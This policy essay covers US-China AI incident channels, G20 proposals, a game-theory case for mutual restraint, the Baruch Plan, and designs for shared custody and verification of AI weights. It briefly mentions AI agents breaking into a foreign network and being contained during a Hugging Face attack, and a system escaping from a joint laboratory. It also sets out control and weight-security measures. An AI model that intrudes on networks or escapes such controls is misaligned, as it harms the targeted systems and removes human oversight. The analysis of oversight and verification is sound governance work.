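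Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and left chip export controls out of the proposal. Four days later, Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that the two governments had just held an AI dialogue while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails.

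#### The September agreement

After Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Their descriptions of the AI agreement differ:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
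| Subject | Risks and benefits of "SI" | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Work expected | Checks before release, human authority over important decisions, incident alerts | No matching list of topics |

The American list comes from Bessent's later remarks, which *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (EconoTimes, 2026) compares with China's public summary. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in the Chinese account of the summit, Xi spoke of jointly preventing the misuse and abuse of AI. "Misuse" suggests that a person is responsible, so an AI agent that breaks into a foreign network during a test might not count, and the two governments could disagree about whether the channel covers such an incident.

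Neither government has published a definition of an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it is unclear what the notifications would contain. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the original American proposal covered incidents that count as national security threats. That threshold would exclude many incidents. Australian officials first rated the Medicare breach as low-impact, so Beijing might never have heard about a similar breach in China through the channel.

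Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said that the talks must not drift towards "global governance".

#### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that both sides expected to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports that he also described a direct channel for the two sides to alert each other to serious incidents. He warned that the two countries' interests would not always coincide.

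On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Three days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (2026). At the summit, Trump opposed global regulation that could stifle AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that China's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism.

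On 20 November, after American officials had returned home, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved. He added that competition over AI would continue, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement from the talks mentions the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

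On the same day, Trump said that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when anyone would negotiate them. Trump objects to an international regulator but seems willing to make a private arrangement with one other leader. Such an arrangement could work for a crisis between the two countries, but everyone else would have no say in it.

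#### Whether the channel works yet

As of early December, there is no public evidence that the channel could carry a warning in an emergency. In mid-November, EconoTimes reported that public materials did not specify who would staff it, what each side had to report or what should happen after an alert. If officials held the exchange due in November separately from the summit, neither government appears to have announced it, though the two governments may have made progress in private.

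Even a working hotline is useful only if the other side answers. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries need shared criteria for notifying each other and a common understanding of how to respond. Without them, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

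Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after some messages during the Cuban missile crisis had taken hours to arrive. Operators have sent test messages around the clock ever since. American and Chinese officials could send each other a report of a fictional AI incident every month and measure how long it took to reach someone who could shut down a data centre.

An article from Tsinghua University in Beijing notes that an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain American agents during the Hugging Face attack. The article argues that such incidents make sustained communication between China and the United States more important. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive. Hashes and network addresses would qualify.

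### What the G20 has produced

The leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, do not meet in Miami until 14–15 December, and the American hosts have shortened the agenda, according to HuffPost Greece's *Χωρίς ΔΝΤ και Παγκόσμια Τράπεζα η σύνοδος κορυφής των G20*. The group's innovation ministers agreed on a joint statement in September, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). But just before they met, Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* that the United States planned to press members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. The Miami summit is therefore unlikely to create a new institution.

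Britain takes over the presidency in 2027 and has larger plans. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that on 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an agreement based on human control, transparency, independent verification and maximising the benefits. His proposed Manchester Compact would include incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). The leaders' summit is not until November 2027, and Burnham said the world could not wait that long. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), relaying a Politico report, lists three obstacles: American reservations, Chinese ambitions and pressure from technology companies.

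Other forums are open to more countries. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, the UN held a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6–7 July, and leaders at another summit this summer discussed sharing information about incidents.

### Why restraint depends on confidence

Two governments may both prefer to hold back from building or running a dangerous system, yet go ahead because each fears that the other will. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare.

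The numbers below are invented. Each cell gives the value of the outcome to country A and then to country B:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 8 |
| **A races** | 8, 0 | 4, 4 |

If A knows that B will hold back, A should too, because 10 is better than 8. If A knows that B will race, A should race, because 4 is better than 0. It is therefore stable for both countries to hold back or for both to race, although both would be better off holding back.

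In practice A can only estimate the chance, p, that B will hold back:

Value of holding back = 10p

Value of racing = 8p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 4p

Holding back is better when p is above two-thirds. If A is 70% confident, holding back is worth 7 and racing is worth 6.8. At 60%, holding back is worth 6 and racing is worth 6.4. A small loss of trust, perhaps from a misread message or a new trade restriction, can therefore start a race that neither country wants.

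The governments also have to trust each other. If government A trusts government B but learns that B doubts A, A should expect B to race and will have to race as well. Restraint therefore achieves little unless each government lets the other see it.

Inspections can help even if they don't make either side more trusting. Suppose inspectors would catch B early enough for A to restart its own work and end up with 3 instead of 0. Holding back is then worth 10p + 3(1 − p), which beats racing whenever p is above one-third, so A now holds back at 60% confidence.

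All this assumes that winning the race alone is worth less than joint restraint. Suppose an uncontested lead would be worth 12 if the system stayed under control, but there is a one-in-three chance of losing control and getting nothing. The average is 8, as in the table. A leader who thinks the risk is only 10% would value the lead at 10.8, more than the 10 from joint restraint. If the rest of the table stayed the same, that leader would be in a prisoner's dilemma and would race however much he trusted the other side. The two governments would first have to make cheating less rewarding or agree about the danger, so sharing test results may matter as much as exchanging promises.

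### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly used its first resolution to create a commission on atomic energy. That March, an American committee advised by Robert Oppenheimer published the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. The committee did not believe inspection alone would be enough. A reactor for electricity and a reactor for bombs have much in common, so inspectors would have to guess how a country intended to use its plant.

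The committee proposed that an international authority run the dangerous activities itself, from uranium mining to the production of bomb material, and that countries keep only the safe ones. This would make inspection much easier, because any national plant for making bomb material would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, an elderly financier, to present the plan to the UN commission. Baruch made it tougher by insisting that punishment for violators be certain and that no country be able to use its Security Council veto to escape it. On 14 June 1946 he offered that the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and give the authority its knowledge of how to produce atomic energy, but only after countries had agreed on a system of control and put it into effective operation.

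Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed almost the opposite order:

| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| First | An international authority surveys uranium supplies and takes control of dangerous plants | Countries ban atomic weapons and destroy all stocks within three months |
| Afterwards | The United States gives up its bombs and knowledge in stages | Countries work out methods of control |
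| Punishment | International, with no veto | National laws, with the Security Council veto unchanged |
| Who is exposed meanwhile | The Soviet Union | The United States |

Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would give up its chance to build a bomb while the United States still had some. It would also open its territory to surveys, which would help American planners find targets. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would destroy its only bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. In either case, if the other side then cheated, the country that had complied could not recover what it had given up and would receive the zero payoff in the assurance game.

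Other events that summer made trust harder. The United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in July, while the commission was meeting. In August Truman signed a law that stopped the government from sharing atomic secrets even with Britain. The Soviet Union was secretly working on its own bomb.

The commission approved a version of the American plan at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no practical effect, because the Soviet Union could block the plan in the Security Council. In 1947 the Soviet Union offered periodic inspections of declared plants but still refused international ownership. It tested its first bomb in August 1949.

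A better sequence might not have saved the plan, because Stalin probably wanted a bomb on any terms and the dispute over the veto was serious in itself. But later agreements avoided the sequencing problem by having both sides make concessions at the same time. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed their medium-range missiles over the same three years, and each country's inspectors monitored the other.

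A government can share access to an AI system in steps, even though it can't usefully hand over the system itself in parts, since part of a file of weights is of little use to anyone. It might first let foreign observers see that the machines are off, then share control of the encryption key, and only later allow joint tests. The other government could match each step by opening one of its own laboratories.

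### What shared custody would need

Shared custody means two or more governments hold one system and none can run it alone. The system's location is the easiest part to arrange.

#### The site and its guards

The site could be small, since it would hold and run only one copy of the system. It would need its own power supply, no connection to outside networks, and shielding against radio signals. If it stood in the United States or China, the host could storm it in a crisis. A neutral country would be fairer but might be unable to defend the site against either of them.

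Guards from each government would watch the building and one another. They could not hold off an army, but they could raise the alarm and destroy their parts of the key. Both sides would worry about hidden functions in the computers, particularly if one country had designed the chips. To check, they could buy more machines than they needed, pick some at random for the site and take others apart.

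#### Who may run it

Britain and the United States shared control of the Thor nuclear missiles in Britain from 1958 to 1963. A British officer and an American officer each had a key, and a launch required both keys. Governments sharing control of an AI system could agree that any one of them may switch it off, but that all must consent to start it or delete it.

Cryptographers can divide a key in a similar way. In a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979, the key is the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis. Suppose the key is 7 and the line is y = 7 + 3x. The United States receives the point (1, 10), China receives (2, 13) and a neutral country receives (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and find the key. One country alone can't, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use much larger numbers and a different kind of arithmetic,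 but the principle is the same.

With this arrangement, the United States and the neutral country could run the system without China. If the members want to require every government's agreement, they can use a curve that needs three points. Any member could then permanently block the system by losing its share, so the choice between two and three points is political.

Splitting the key protects the weights while they are stored. To run the system, the members have to put the key back together, and whoever controls the machine might then copy the weights from its memory. Some chips have protected areas meant to prevent this. But in October 2025, researchers with physical access to current Intel and AMD server processors extracted secret keys from such areas using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The guards would therefore have to stay with the machines whenever they were on.

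The site can also limit how quickly information leaves. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research proposed such limits in 2024 as a defence against the theft of weights. A connection that carried 10,000 bits a second would be fast enough for written answers, but a terabyte of weights, or 8 trillion bits, would take about 25 years to leave through it. The same connection could still carry about 39 gigabytes of answers in a year, which might help someone train an imitation, so people should also check what the system is asked and how much it writes.

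#### Proof that nobody kept a copy

This is the part that might sink the agreement. Before the system reached the joint site, its owner could have copied it.

Nuclear inspectors have handled a similar problem. In 1993 South Africa revealed that it had built six atomic bombs and taken them apart. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compared the enrichment plant's production records with the uranium the country still had, which gave them a fair chance of noticing if a bomb's worth was missing. This method works because a plant can make only so much uranium, and the same uranium can't be in two places. It wouldn't work for an AI model's weights, because an owner can copy them perfectly without reducing the original or using up anything that inspectors can count.

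Inspectors could still interview engineers, examine backups and transfer logs, and reward anyone who reports a hidden copy. They could also search declared computers for files with a matching hash, though someone could evade this search by changing one weight. None of this would prove that no copy exists, so the agreement would have to remain worthwhile even if one did, for example by giving every member the findings it needs to defend against the system. The agreement could also focus on preventing large-scale use of a copy, which is easier to detect than storage.

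### What inspectors can verify now

Verification works best on activities that use many chips and much electricity:

| Promise | Main evidence | How well inspectors could check it today |
|---|---|---|
| Not to train a very large new model | Satellite images, power use, chip sales, visits | Fairly well for large sites, less well if the work is spread over many small ones |
| To train a model only as declared | Training records and repeated calculations | Partly; nobody has tested the methods against a determined state |
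| Not to run many copies | Monitors on chips and networks | Partly, if the owner declares the data centre |
| To run a copy only at the joint site | Guards, cameras, seals and shared keys | Well for that copy |
| To keep no other copy | Logs, interviews and whistleblowers | Poorly |

In 2023, Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, described one way to check a training run. The chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights, and the developer would keep the data, code and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors would then pick a short stretch of the training, repeat it and see whether it led from one recorded version to the next. They would also track chip sales so that the developer could not do forbidden training on undeclared machines. The checks could take place inside the developer's building, which would protect its secrets.

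Ordinary chips do not keep such records for inspectors. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues identify six largely independent ways to verify compliance, including security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices and programmes for whistleblowers. Using several would make cheating harder, because a state would have to defeat all of them. But they warn that engineers have yet to build or properly test many of the tools. They also concentrate on work that uses thousands of advanced chips, and running one stolen copy of a system on a few servers would fall far below that scale.

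So governments could start watching large data centres now, but they could not verify any time soon that a rival had given up a finished system. This is another reason to agree on inspections while the most dangerous systems are still in training.

### A joint laboratory or an inspection agency

Proposals for permanent international control mostly follow one of two models. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, a single secure laboratory that would develop the most advanced AI while its members banned such work everywhere else. The same year, OpenAI's leaders suggested that the world would eventually need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, which would inspect projects above a certain level of capability or computing power.

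| | Joint laboratory | Inspection agency |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the weights | The laboratory | Companies and governments |
| What members give up | Their own most advanced projects | Some secrecy and freedom to build |
| What inspectors look for | Any large project outside the laboratory | Breaches of detailed rules at many sites |
| How it might fail | Members fight over control, or someone steals the system | A member hides a site or expels the inspectors |

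If only a joint laboratory may do the dangerous work, inspectors don't have to judge anyone's intentions, an advantage that Oppenheimer's colleagues saw in 1946. Rivals would also have less reason to race, since they would share the results. But the most powerful system would be in one place, where a theft, an escape or a takeover by one member could affect everyone. American companies would also have to give up the business on which they have spent hundreds of billions of dollars.

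Members would also have to agree on how to divide votes. Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill have suggested learning from Intelsat, the satellite organisation the United States and its partners founded in 1964. Each member's votes depended on its investment, and the American member began with about 61% of the votes. That made it easy for the United States to join, but the Soviet Union stayed out. China would be unlikely to accept an American majority over a system it considered a threat.

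An inspection agency would require less of governments, so they could create one sooner. It could begin with a few large data centres and expand as the methods improved. Its main weakness, as the IAEA's record shows, would be that inspectors can examine only what countries allow. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq carried out secret nuclear work at Tuwaitha, a site that inspectors visited regularly, because they had authority to examine only what Iraq declared. Governments later agreed on wider powers, but each country chooses whether to accept them. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002.

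Once a government has captured a system, an inspection agency would be of limited use unless it could also hold the weights or one share of the key. A small custody site would be closer to what is needed, and much easier to agree on than a laboratory that builds new systems. Burnham's compact would cover incident reports and independent checks, but its published outline does not include custody. The United States has ruled out global governance and asked the G20 not to create new oversight bodies, so any shared site in the near future would probably require a direct deal between Washington and Beijing.
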